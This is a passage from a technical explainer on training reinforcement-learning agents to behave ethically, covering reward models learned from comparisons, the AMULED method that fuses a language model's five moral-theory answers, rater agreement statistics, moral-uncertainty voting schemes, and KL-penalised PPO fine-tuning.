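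This is an efficient use of feedback, because one correction covers every situation with the same morally relevant facts, which a preference between two trips isn't guaranteed to do. Dargasz's robot needed only 100 episodes with the judge to learn its rules and their order, although it had already spent thousands of episodes learning how to deliver packages and rescue people. In 1,000 test episodes, it delivered the package every time and carried out a rescue in all 631 episodes in which someone ended up in the water. It pushed someone off the bridge in 44 episodes, the same number in which its two duties conflicted.

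The judge was a program with the rules and their ranking already written into it. The experiment therefore shows that the robot can recover a consistent set of reasons from corrections, but it doesn't show that people would supply a consistent set. Dargasz suggests that a group of stakeholders could act as the judge. Her published update procedure adds rankings and never removes them, so if two stakeholders gave opposite corrections about which of two rules takes priority, each rule would end up ranked above the other.

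Even when the judge was a program, its definitions of the duties differed from the robot's. The judge counted stepping onto an occupied bridge as a violation, while the robot had learned only to avoid actual pushes. The judge required the robot to rescue whoever had fallen in first, but the robot went to the nearest person. The rules set the robot's duties, but it had learned how to carry them out from separate rewards that did not match the judge's criteria. Human judges would need to say what counts as fulfilling a duty as well as which duty applies.

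### Language models in place of people

Dubey and colleagues lacked enough human judgements, so they used judgements from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They defend the choice partly by citing research in which people tended to agree with language models' moral assessments. *A moral Turing test* describes a similar recent experiment. Thirty people and two versions of GPT-3.5, an early language model, answered moral dilemmas, and 153 other participants read the answers and guessed whether a person or a machine wrote each one. Studies like this test how readers react to written answers. A fluent justification may persuade someone who would have chosen differently alone, so these studies are indirect evidence about whether a model can replace that person as a judge.

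A more direct method is to give people and models the same cases. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, did this with 500 short moral scenarios. Three people from a pool of five judged each one, for example by deciding whether an action was wrong or an excuse reasonable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict on 88% to 89% of the scenarios. Pairs of human annotators agreed with each other 88.1% of the time. This implies that the average annotator matched the majority on about 94% of scenarios, though that figure is raised by counting the annotator's own vote in the majority. On short, clear cases, good models match the majority almost as often as a typical annotator does.

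The annotators' reasons matched the models' less well. In one scenario, someone refuses to pay at a toll booth because the car is stolen. All three annotators and all the models rejected the excuse, but two of the annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. Across the scenarios about duties and excuses, the annotators most often chose "irrelevant", and the models most often chose "morally wrong".

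Part of this gap arises because people also differ from one another in the reasons they choose. When annotators picked the principles behind an everyday wrong, the average overlap between two people's selections was 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the overlap between a person and a model was 0.35. Machidon and colleagues also caution that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict. Still, the difference in reasons matters if designers want to reuse the ethical layer. If people object to waking a baby because the parents asked for quiet, their verdict will change when the parents ask for the baby to be fed, but a scorer that penalizes every disturbance will still count waking the baby as wrong.

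*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) found a similar pattern with a doctor who either stays silent about fraudulent billing or reports it. Five models ranked the doctor's moral character in the same order as two groups of people, 867 in total. But the models portrayed whistleblowers as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did.

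Averaging can also make a model look more consistent than it is. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested whether models' choices among moral violations form a stable ranking. When the researchers averaged the results over different scenario sets and presentation orders, the models appeared to share a ranking much like the typical human one. But Gemini's consistency disappeared when they examined each set separately. Consistency on average is of little use to an agent, because it faces situations one at a time.

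Even the labels on the options can change the answer. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' responses were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld. AMULED's prompt numbers the robot's moves from 0 to 3, always with "up" first. An easy test would be to shuffle the numbers and check that the scores follow the moves.

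### A stronger pull towards inaction

Omission bias came up in the collision study as a possible failing of human raters, but it seems to be worse in language models. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with people on dilemmas with two versions, in which doing nothing leads to opposite outcomes. Somebody who cares about the outcome should therefore act in exactly one version. The models preferred doing nothing more strongly than people did. The models' answers also depended on whether a question was framed so that "yes" or "no" led to a given result, a bias that human participants did not share, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

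Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *OMIT the Action* that the comparison used only 13 pairs of dilemmas and a few families of models. They took dilemmas from an existing collection, had a language model rewrite each in two versions, and kept 218 pairs. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend nearby knows how to kill it painlessly. In the first version, the friend will kill the deer only if the driver asks, and in the second, the friend will kill it unless the driver objects. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second, so its only consistent preference is for inaction.

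For 45.0% of the pairs, GPT-4o-mini, the model behind AMULED's scores, chose inaction in both versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for 17.9%, and GPT-4o, the larger model in the same family as GPT-4o-mini, for 6.0%. These rates are higher than everyday cases would produce, because Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which a model gave conflicting answers when asked to play five kinds of moral philosopher. The eight models in their main test averaged 30% on these dilemmas and 17% on a random sample from the larger pool. Lee and colleagues did not test people, so the evidence that models are worse than humans comes from Cheung and colleagues.

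A model that rarely chooses inaction in both versions can still be a poor judge. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so only 6.3% of the time, but it chose action in both versions 22.7% of the time, which is just as inconsistent. The wording of the prompt also affects the rate of double inaction. When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step, as AMULED's prompt also does, the rate fell to 27.1%. It fell to 19.7% when the model had to state a general principle before answering. But it rose to 58.7% when the model had to give a provisional answer and then imagine the situation with the default reversed.

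In AMULED, this bias could matter most on the road, where doing nothing naturally means going straight. Dubey and colleagues found that the agent guided only by consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results, stayed in its lane more and rescued fewer grandmothers than the other agents. They describe this as favouring inaction. It may be the same bias, but the agent was also meant to keep lane changes rare, and that goal could explain the result. The milk robot has no option to stand still, so the bias has fewer chances to affect its choices.

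GPT-4o-mini made a more basic mistake in the milk task. It sometimes identified a sleeping baby to the right and judged that waking it would be wrong, but still recommended going right because that led towards the milk. Going up would have brought the robot just as close without waking the baby. GPT-4o handled a similar prompt better. All these models are well behind the best ones available at the end of 2026, and a newer judge would probably make fewer such mistakes. A designer still has to check that the judge reads the map correctly, even if its values are sound.

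Stand-in feedback can also rank answers soundly but fail as a training signal. In *Training Ethical Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Duarte-Vasquez, Thapa and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to choose between pairs of written moral justifications, trained reward models on its choices, and used those reward models to train a small language model. The small model's accuracy on questions about virtues was 78.6% after it learned from labelled examples, but fell to 56.4% after reinforcement learning, about the same as before any training.

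The researchers blame badly scaled rewards, because even well-reasoned answers received low scores. Another possible cause is that Gemini judged pairs that included its own writing. The reward models may have learned to recognise Gemini's style, which a much smaller model could not reproduce.

### Where the feedback really came from

In the main studies of ethical agents, programs produced most of the feedback. Such feedback is often called "human" because it imitates human feedback.

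| Study | Form of feedback | Actual source | Did people judge conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Lin | Records of "human" behaviour | Simulated people who followed programmed rules | No |
| Dubey and colleagues, AMULED | Probabilities for each action | GPT-4o-mini | No |
| Dubey and colleagues, "human" comparison | Probabilities for each action | Programmed policies that followed ethical rules | No |
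| *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* | Obligations with reasons | Programmed judge | No |
| Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues | Comparisons of written justifications | Gemini 1.5 Pro | No, though people had labelled the original scenarios |
| Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley | Counts of violations | Programmed detector | No |
| *The Ethical Decision Head* | Comparisons of trajectories | Two people from a college population | Yes |

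The comparison agent in AMULED learned from policies written by Dubey and colleagues. These policies act partly at random but give higher probabilities to actions that serve the ethical goals, such as going to a crying baby. The agent's reward for an action was the probability that the policies gave that action. AMULED did better than this agent on Finding Milk, and on the road it rescued more grandmothers. These results show that a language model's judgements can be more useful than one particular set of programmed rules, but not how they compare with people's judgements.

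Dubey and colleagues leave that comparison to future work. They propose asking ordinary participants how acceptable they find the agent's decisions, and asking ethicists whether the decisions fit the moral theories behind them. Ideally, participants would judge the situations before seeing the language model's recommendations, so that its explanations could not sway them.

### Choosing raters and handling disagreement

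If 70% of people would choose the first of two options, two randomly chosen raters will both choose it 49% of the time, split 42% of the time, and both choose the minority option 9% of the time. Asking the same two raters more questions reveals more about their own views but not about anyone else's. If the population is evenly divided on a question, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way with 25 raters and about 10 with 100.

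A designer has to choose how many people take part and how many judge each case. Three judgements per case are enough for a majority on a yes-or-no question, and Machidon and colleagues used that number, but their five participants cannot represent the public. For a small project, thirty people with at least five judging each case seems a sensible start, though this is a rule of thumb, not an established threshold. All thirty should also judge a few cases in common, so that the designer can compare any two raters directly.

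The raters should include the people the agent will affect. For the car, this means pedestrians as well as drivers, and for the milk robot, parents as well as people who want the milk. Machidon and colleagues note that their annotators had a broadly Central European background and do not present the results as culturally representative. Before pooling the answers, the designer should check whether they differ between groups, because a large group can outvote a small one that bears most of the risk.

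Simple percentages can exaggerate agreement. Suppose two raters each find 90% of the robot's moves acceptable. If they answered at random in those proportions, they would still agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for two raters, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If these raters agree on 88% of moves, kappa is $(0.88 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82)$, or about 0.33, which is weak. Machidon and colleagues' annotators also agreed about 88% of the time, but their verdicts were more evenly divided. Their Fleiss' kappa, a similar statistic for more than two raters, was 0.755. When raters can choose several reasons at once, the usual measure is Jaccard overlap, which is the number of reasons both raters chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose.

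The designer should calculate these figures before training and keep the individual answers. In the collision study, the researchers did not keep agreement statistics from the rounds in which graders tested the codebook. Showing some raters the same case twice, with the options reordered, also helps. If people contradict themselves, the question may be unclear, and a low agreement score would then be weak evidence about their morals.

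When raters disagree, the designer should first find out why. If one rater thought a baby was awake and another thought it was asleep, the picture or the instructions need fixing. Revising the codebook until the graders agreed made sense in the collision study because they were applying fixed rules. Doing the same for moral preferences would be a mistake, since it would remove the disagreement the designer wants to measure.

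If the disagreement is moral, the reward model can learn from the proportion of raters who chose each option, so that a 60–40 split produces only a slight preference. A majority vote would treat that split as unanimous. Asking raters to explain their choices in contested cases shows whether they weigh the same facts differently or care about different facts. If opinion stays evenly divided and the harm is minor, the ethical score can be neutral and leave the choice to the base policy. When someone could be badly hurt, the designer should settle the case openly with the people at risk before training begins, because a neutral score would leave the choice to a policy that ignores the harm.

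A team that uses a language model can apply the same checks to it. The model and a panel of people should judge the same sample of situations from the agent's task, including contested ones, and the team should compare their verdicts case by case. In some cases, the team should renumber the actions and reverse the default. Adding more models to the panel would not make up for a lack of people, because the three leading models in Machidon and colleagues' study agreed with one another more often than the human annotators did.

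## Turning feedback into a score for each action

Reinforcement learning needs a number for every action the agent takes, but raters provide comparisons and language models write paragraphs of reasoning. *The Ethical Decision Head* uses a reward model to convert comparisons into numbers, the usual method for human feedback. To merge its language model's five moral answers, AMULED uses a formula that engineers developed for combining sensor readings.

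### Scores learned from comparisons

In the collision study, the reward model $R$ scores one action at a time, and the score of a whole trip is the sum of the scores of its actions. Nobody tells the network what the numbers should be. Training adjusts them until the differences between trips predict the raters' choices, according to the Bradley–Terry formula for paired comparisons:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(R(A) - R(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

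The left side is the probability that a rater prefers trip $A$ to trip $B$. Training minimises the average over all comparisons of the loss

$$L = -\big[\,y \ln P(A \succ B) + (1-y)\ln\big(1 - P(A \succ B)\big)\big]$$

where $y$ is 1 if the rater chose $A$ and 0 if the rater chose $B$.

Suppose the network gives a score of 1.2 to a trip that goes round a sleeping baby and 0.4 to a trip that wakes it. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers the quiet trip is 0.69. If the rater prefers the quiet trip, the loss is 0.37 and training widens the gap a little. If the rater prefers the other trip, the loss is 1.17 and training pushes the scores in the opposite direction, more than twice as strongly.

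Over many comparisons, the gap settles where the prediction matches the raters' choices. If 60% of them choose the quiet trip, the best gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, and if 90% choose it, it is about 2.20. When the raters are unanimous, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the formula sets no upper limit on it.

Adding 10 to the scores of both trips would leave every prediction the same, so zero on this scale has no moral meaning, and a negative score doesn't show that an action is wrong. The scores also have to be rescaled to match any other reward before the two can be added. In the collision study, the researchers subtracted the mean from the learned scores, divided by the standard deviation, and limited the results to between −3 and 3. They then added these to the safety reward, using the weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

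If an action's raw score is 1.2, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the rescaled score is 1.6. With a safety penalty of 1, the total is $0.7 \times 1.6 - 0.3$, or 0.82. The cut-off limits the learned score's contribution to 2.1, so a safety penalty has to exceed 7 to outweigh the highest ethical score. This threshold isn't obvious from the weights 0.3 and 0.7 alone, so a designer should work it out before training.

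Rescaling makes an action's score depend on the other actions' scores, so a bad action can score above zero if most of the others are worse. The cut-off can also give hitting four pedestrians the same score as hitting ten. The design allows for an explicit moral rule as well, such as a penalty of 100 for swerving into a pedestrian. The researchers made that penalty too large for any achievable reward to offset, but left it off by default.

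They also trained the reward model alongside the policy, updating it after every 50 rounds of policy training. They had started by updating it every 10 rounds, but made the updates less frequent to reduce overfitting. A reusable ethical layer would need to stop changing at some point, and the designer would have to save the mean and standard deviation along with the network.

### Five answers from one language model

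To get its scores, AMULED first describes the situation to a language model in text. For the milk robot, a program puts the robot's input into words, adds the size of the grid and the available moves, and instructs the model to concentrate on the immediate effect of each move. The driving prompt also states consequences, so the model has little to predict and mainly has to choose an action. For example, the prompt might state that a car one unit away in the left lane will cause a collision, and that a grandmother three units away is close enough to rescue.

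A standing instruction describes the five families of moral theory. One is consequentialist ethics. Deontological ethics judges actions by duties and rules, and virtue ethics judges them by the character they express. Care ethics centres on relationships and attention to particular people, and social justice ethics on fairness and equality. Each family contains four or five theories, 21 in all. Some groupings are awkward. For example, the stated principle of the consequentialist family is to maximise the overall good, but the family includes ethical egoism, the view that an agent should pursue its own interest.

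To get the five answers, Dubey and colleagues send the model the same prompt five times, changing only the credences, or degrees of belief, assigned to each moral view. For the care answer, care ethics has a credence of 1 and the other four views have 0. The model writes out its reasoning, then gives each action a probability, and these must add up to 1. Because all five "ethicists" are the same model given the same description, a misreading of the situation may affect all five answers.

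It is also unclear what the probabilities measure. A probability of 0.8 for steering left could mean that left is very likely the correct choice, or that left is much better than the alternatives. The merging formula relies on the first reading, because it treats each answer as evidence about which action is correct.

### Merging the answers step by step

Suppose the car can go straight, left or right, and a stranded grandmother is in the left lane. In this invented example, four of the views agree exactly, which keeps the arithmetic short:

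| Moral view | Straight | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Deontological | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Virtue | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Social justice | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Care | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

AMULED first measures how far apart each pair of answers is, using the belief Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$D(m_i, m_j) = H\!\left(\frac{m_i + m_j}{2}\right) - \tfrac12 H(m_i) - \tfrac12 H(m_j), \qquad H(m) = -\sum_a m(a)\ln m(a)$$

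Here $m_i$ is the list of probabilities from view $i$. The entropy $H$ is zero when all the belief is on one action and highest when it is spread evenly. The divergence is zero between two identical answers and 0.140 between care and any other view.

The next step is to average each view's divergence from the other four. This average is 0.140 for care and a quarter of that, 0.035, for each of the others. A view's credibility is the inverse of its average divergence, rescaled so that the five credibilities add up to 1. Care gets 1/17, or 5.9%, and each of the others gets 4/17, or 23.5%.

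These figures do not depend on the size of the disagreement. When four answers are identical and the fifth differs, the fifth has a credibility of 1/17 whether it differs slightly or completely. If all five answers were identical, every average would be zero and the formula would divide by zero, so a program needs a special case for unanimity.

AMULED then multiplies the credibility of each answer by its "information volume". When belief is only on single actions, this is $e^{H(m_i)}$, roughly the number of actions over which the answer spreads its belief. With natural logarithms, it is 1.89 for care and 2.80 for the others. After rescaling, care's weight falls to 4.1% and the others rise to 24.0% each. The weighted average of the five answers is then about (0.484, 0.320, 0.196).

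The last main step uses Dempster's rule, which comes from the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence. That theory lets a source put belief on a group of possibilities as well as on single ones. A witness who knows only that one of two brothers broke a window can put all belief on the pair. The rule combines two sources as follows:

$$m(A) = \frac{\sum_{B \cap C = A} m_1(B)\,m_2(C)}{1 - \sum_{B \cap C = \varnothing} m_1(B)\,m_2(C)}$$

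The combination rule multiplies compatible beliefs, discards contradictory combinations, and scales up the rest to add up to 1. AMULED applies the rule four times to combine five copies of the weighted average, which here gives about (0.88, 0.11, 0.01). A final normalisation leaves these figures unchanged because they already add up to 1. They are the ethical scores, so the agent would earn 0.88 for going straight and 0.11 for steering left.

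### Why mild preferences become near certainty

The repeated use of Dempster's rule has a much simpler form. The following is a derivation from the published formulas, not a result that Dubey and colleagues report. The language model puts belief only on single actions and never on a group such as "left or right". Two single actions are compatible only when they are the same action, so the rule discards every product of two different ones. Combining the weighted average $w$ with itself once gives $w(a)^2$, rescaled to add up to 1. With five copies, the score is

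$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{w(a)^5}{\sum_b w(b)^5}$$

If the average is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the fifth powers are 0.03125, 0.00243 and 0.00032, and dividing each by their sum gives about (0.92, 0.07, 0.01). The odds between the first two actions rise from 5:3 to almost 13:1. With only two actions, a 60–40 split becomes 88–12, whereas a reward model trained on raters who split 60–40 would be fitted to reproduce that split.

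The exponent is the number of views. With ten views and the same average, the leading action would score 0.994, even though it would be no better a choice. A designer who consults more moral theories to make the agent more cautious could therefore increase its certainty instead.

Multiplying would make sense if each copy were a separate piece of evidence. Dempster's rule assumes that the sources are independent, and *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule* (2013) reports a common criticism that it can be hard to know when they are. Black (2013), in *Is Shafer General Bayes?*, gives the example of two experimenters who each estimate the probability of heads at 0.25, which the rule combines into 0.1. Black accepts that this may be reasonable if their evidence is independent, but not if it is similar. Multiplying is even harder to justify in AMULED, because five copies of one average provide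 no more evidence than one copy.

Averaging before combining fixes a serious fault in Dempster's rule. In an example of Zadeh's that Black recounts, one source is almost sure of A, another is almost sure of C, and both give B a tiny probability. If each source splits its belief 99% to 1%, Dempster's rule makes B certain, because B is the only option to which both sources give any probability. Averaging first leaves A and C with about half the belief each. For moral views, this prevents an action with almost no support from either of two theories from winning merely because each theory gives no support to the other's favourite.

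High certainty may still move the scores further from human judgement. In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026) gave 32 open language models dilemmas about self-driving cars, then repeated the test while randomly disabling part of each model's attention mechanism, which made the models less certain overall. At the higher of two settings, the preferences of 24 models moved closer to those of people in an earlier survey, while seven moved further away and one did not change.

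This is only indirect evidence against sharpening, because the disturbance could change which option a model preferred, whereas raising to the fifth power never changes which action ranks first. Kwon and colleagues also found that confidence varied more from one model to another than from one moral question to another, which bears on the information-volume step. People were sure about saving more lives but unsure about whether to intervene, while most models were about equally confident on both. If the probabilities that AMULED requests behave similarly, part of what the formula counts as moral confidence could depend on the model used rather than the moral question.

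### Moral dissent and broken sensors

Discounting unusual answers makes good sense in engineering, where bad weather, communication problems or a failed sensor can produce conflicting readings. *Multi-sensor data fusion based on a generalised belief divergence measure* (Xiao, 2018) describes a method closely related to the one AMULED borrows. Changing Dempster's rule does not help when a sensor has failed, so Xiao's method reduces the weight of conflicting readings before combining them.

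In one test, three sensors measured a motor's vibration to identify which of three faults it had. At one frequency, the readings from two sensors gave beliefs of 0.82 and 0.57 that the rotor was misaligned. The third sensor's readings gave a belief of only 0.24, with another 0.75 assigned to the whole set of faults because the readings couldn't distinguish between them. The weighted average for misalignment was 0.53, and the combined belief was 0.90, in line with the correct diagnosis.

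A sensor that disagrees with the others about a motor fault is probably wrong, and engineers can check the motor to find out. A care ethicist who disagrees with four colleagues may have noticed something they overlooked, which is the main reason to consult one. Unlike the motor sensor, a moral view in AMULED also cannot abstain. If it gives no guidance, its belief has to be spread evenly over the actions, which gives it the highest possible information volume.

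The opposite happens to a view that strongly favors one action. In the driving example, if care's certainty that the car should steer left rose from 80% to 100%, its information volume would fall to 1 and its weight would fall from 4.1% to 2.2%. The final score for steering left would drop from 0.112 to 0.099. Care would lose influence as its certainty increased, which is hard to justify in a method meant to respect several moral views.

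Dubey and colleagues expect simple averages and votes to work when the views largely agree, but want a more nuanced method when they conflict. They argue that measuring both conflict and uncertainty comes closer to how people weigh different moral considerations. They describe the five separate families as a first step, chosen because it is transparent and easy to analyse, and suggest that later versions could adjust the weights to suit different cultures. They also concede that merging may make some subtleties of moral tension less visible.

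The paper's case for discounting outlying answers is stronger for errors than for moral conflict. If the language model misreads the map in one of its five answers, discounting that answer is useful. The same would be true if people replaced the model and one of them tried to corrupt the agent, a danger the paper gives as a reason for having several evaluators. But the formula receives only the probabilities, so it would give a mistaken answer, a malicious answer and a principled minority view the same weight if their probabilities were the same.

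### Votes, averages and maximum belief

Simpler formulas can turn the same five answers into very different scores. A majority vote gives 1 to the action that the most views rank first and 0 to the rest. Mean belief averages the probabilities with equal weights. Maximum belief takes the highest probability that any view gives each action, then rescales. The driving example comes out as follows:

| Method | Straight | Left | Right |
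|---|---|---|---|
| AMULED's fusion | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Majority vote | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mean belief | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Maximum belief | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.13 |

Mean belief makes this nearly a tie, which seems a fair description of four mild opinions against one strong one. Maximum belief favours the rescue because it counts only the strongest view. That protects a strongly held minority view, but it would also let a single misreading decide the outcome.

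Dubey and colleagues trained agents with each of these methods and measured them over 50 episodes. They counted babies soothed and woken in the milk task, and lane changes and rescues on the road. AMULED's fusion mostly did best, except on lane changes. In the milk task, its results were closest to those of maximum belief on both measures. On the road, its number of rescues was similar to the majority vote's, but its number of lane changes was not.

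These results are some reason to prefer the fusion on these two tasks. However, the comparison leaves out collisions and the number of steps to the milk, so it doesn't show how much performance on those measures was lost to get better ethical results. It also scores every method against goals that the designers had fixed in advance, such as rescuing as many grandmothers as possible. It therefore tests which formula best serves those goals, not which one deals most fairly with disagreement, because a method that gave more weight to a view opposed to the goals would score worse.

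The methods differ both in which action they reward most and in how strongly they favor it. A gap of 0.02 between two actions gives an agent little incentive to change its behavior, while a gap of 0.77 gives it a strong one. Raising the mean belief to the fifth power too would have separated the two effects. In the driving example, that would give 0.56 for straight and 0.44 for left, so the unequal weights account for much of the remaining difference from 0.88 and 0.11. The size of the gap is unlikely to explain all of the results, because the fusion did not behave most like the majority vote in the milk task, as that explanation would predict.

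### When moral theories measure different things

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) examines how an agent should act when its designer is unsure which moral theory is right. It gives each theory $i$ a credence $C_i$ and a function $W_i$ that rates how choice-worthy each action is. Choosing the action with the highest weighted sum $\sum_i C_i W_i$ requires every theory to use the same units.

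The main example is the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will hit $X$ people unless the agent flips a switch, which diverts it into one bystander. A utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, so flipping the switch scores −1 and doing nothing scores $-X$. A deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes, so flipping scores −1 and doing nothing scores 0. With equal credence in the two theories, flipping has the higher weighted sum when $X$ is more than 2.

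If the deontological rating is written as −10 instead of −1, the theory still prefers the same action, but the weighted sum favours the switch only when $X$ is more than 11. Ecoffet and Lehman argue that there is no way to tell which number is correct, because one theory counts people harmed and the other measures the agent's responsibility for harm.

They propose instead that each theory should have influence in proportion to its credence, whatever its units. One method, variance voting, chooses the action with the highest value of

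$$\sum_i C_i\,\frac{Q_i(s,a) - \mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i}$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the total choice-worthiness, under theory $i$, of taking action $a$ and then following the agent's compromise policy. $\mu_i(s)$ is the average of $Q_i(s,a)$ over the available actions, and $\sigma_i$ is the typical spread of the theory's ratings around that average across all the situations the agent meets. Multiplying a theory's ratings by 10 also multiplies its spread by 10, so the result stays the same.

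Because the spread covers many situations, a theory still has more influence on a decision when more than usual is at stake under that theory. Suppose each episode contains just one trolley decision, with $X$ anywhere between 1 and 10. With equal credences, the agent would flip the switch when $X$ is above about 6.2, whether the deontological rating is −1 or −10.

AMULED avoids the problem of units more crudely. In every situation, each view's probabilities add up to 1, and so do the final scores. A choice that affects only a baby's nap can therefore produce the same scores as one that affects somebody's life. The only way to represent high stakes is to concentrate a view's belief, but the information-volume step then reduces that view's weight.

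Nash voting, the other method that Ecoffet and Lehman tested, has its own failures. It gives each theory a budget of votes, and a separate learning agent decides how to spend it. In a single trolley problem, the theory with the higher credence always won, however many people were on the track, because saving votes had no benefit. In a version with three options, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing. Nash voting only ever chose to push the man or do nothing. Variance voting chose the compromise of diverting the trolley when the credences were close.

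Variance voting went wrong when the researchers added a "doomsday" option, which scored −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological theory. Although the option was never the best choice under either theory, it widened the range of utilitarian scores so much that the gap between one death and several looked small, and the agent then often let the trolley run. Arrow's theorem implies that some such defect is unavoidable, because any deterministic voting method that respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options must let one voter dictate the outcome. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore recommend no single method and suggest choosing according to the task.

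Their work also shows why a view should take later moves into account. In another version, the agent has to lie to a guard before it can push the man. The utilitarian theory doesn't penalize the lie and favors the push. If its ratings assume that it will also control the next move, it votes heavily for lying and then loses the vote on pushing. The agent has then lied without achieving anything, which is pointless or worse under both theories. Ecoffet and Lehman largely solved this by training each theory's ratings on what the agent actually does next. AMULED's views rate one move at a time and don't account for how the others will vote later.

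These experiments used small grid worlds and a single training run for each variant, so they illustrate how the methods behave but do not show which is best. They also required a numerical rating function for every theory. Writing one for care ethics would be difficult, and AMULED's prompts remove the need for one.

Both approaches leave the designer to decide what counts as a separate theory. Ecoffet and Lehman describe a voting rule under which utilitarianism, with a credence of 60%, beats deontology, with 40%. Splitting deontology into two variants that agree about the case reverses the result, so they rejected the rule. AMULED's formula is open to the same objection. If the designer of the driving example split care into two views that gave identical answers, their combined weight would rise from 4% to 14%, and the score for steering left would rise from 0.11 to 0.26.

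A designer can check how much these choices matter without querying the language model again. All the methods in the table start from the same five answers, so the designer can save those answers and recalculate the scores with each method. Where every method gives the same action the highest score by a clear margin, the choice of formula hardly matters. The remaining situations are worth showing to human raters before training starts.

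## Fine-tuning the trained agent on the ethical score

Once each action has an ethical score, the designer can train the agent to earn it.

### The training loop

In AMULED, the stage has four steps:

1. Copy the base policy. The original stays frozen as a reference, and only the copy will change.
2. Let the copy act in the task for a batch of steps, and record each situation and the action it chose.
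3. Reward each step with the ethical score of the chosen action, minus a KL penalty for departing from the base policy.
4. Update the copy so that actions that earned more than expected become more likely, then return to step 2.

The reward for one step can be written as

$$r_t = \text{score}(s_t,a_t) - \lambda \ln\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi$ is the copy in training and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is positive for an action that the copy now favours more than the base policy did, and negative for one it favours less. Its average over the copy's own choices is the KL divergence.

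Dubey and colleagues write the penalty as the divergence itself, which could lead to a programming mistake. If a program computes the divergence over all available actions and subtracts it from the reward, every action in the situation loses the same amount. The penalty then gives the agent no reason to prefer one of those actions to another, and only discourages it from entering situations where the two policies differ. Using the logarithm for the chosen action avoids this problem.

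The updates in step 4 use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm. Alongside the policy, PPO trains a second network to predict how much reward is still to come from each situation. If an action leads to more reward than predicted, its advantage $A$ is positive and PPO makes the action more likely. If the advantage is negative, PPO makes it less likely. To keep one lucky batch from changing the policy too much, PPO maximises the average of

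$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

Here $\rho$ is the action's new probability divided by its probability when the agent collected the batch, and "clip" keeps this ratio within the stated limits. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and the policy gave "up" a probability of 0.5. If going up turned out better than expected, the objective increases as that probability rises to 0.6, then stays flat. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani et al., 2026) uses the same clipped objective for language models.

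Clipping limits each update, but the policy can still drift far over many batches. Only the KL penalty keeps it close to the base policy. The penalty is also the only part of the reward meant to protect the task, because AMULED drops the task reward. Reaching the milk or colliding now affects the reward only if the language model takes it into account in its scores.

### How far the score can change a choice

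For a single decision, the effect of $\lambda$ has an exact formula. The agent is looking for probabilities $\pi(a)$ that maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\text{score}(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a)}$$

Moving a little probability from one action to another changes this total by the difference between their values of $\text{score}(a) - \lambda\ln[\pi(a)/\pi_{\text{base}}(a)]$. At the maximum no such move helps, so this quantity must be the same for every action. Solving for $\pi$ gives

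$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(a)\, e^{\,\text{score}(a)/\lambda}$$

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, give the same formula for language models.

Suppose the base policy goes right with probability 0.6 and up with probability 0.4. A sleeping baby lies to the right, so "right" has an ethical score of 0.1 and "up" has 0.9. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the weights are $0.6\,e^{0.2} \approx 0.73$ and $0.4\,e^{1.8} \approx 2.42$. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.23 for right and 0.77 for up. With $\lambda = 2$, the weights are almost equal and each move gets about 0.50, so the robot would still wake the baby about half the time.

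A move that the base policy almost never makes is much harder to change. The table shows the tuned probability of "up" with the same two scores, first when it starts at 0.4 and then when it starts at 0.001:

| $\lambda$ | "Up" starts at 0.4 | "Up" starts at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.0015 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | above 0.999 | 0.75 |

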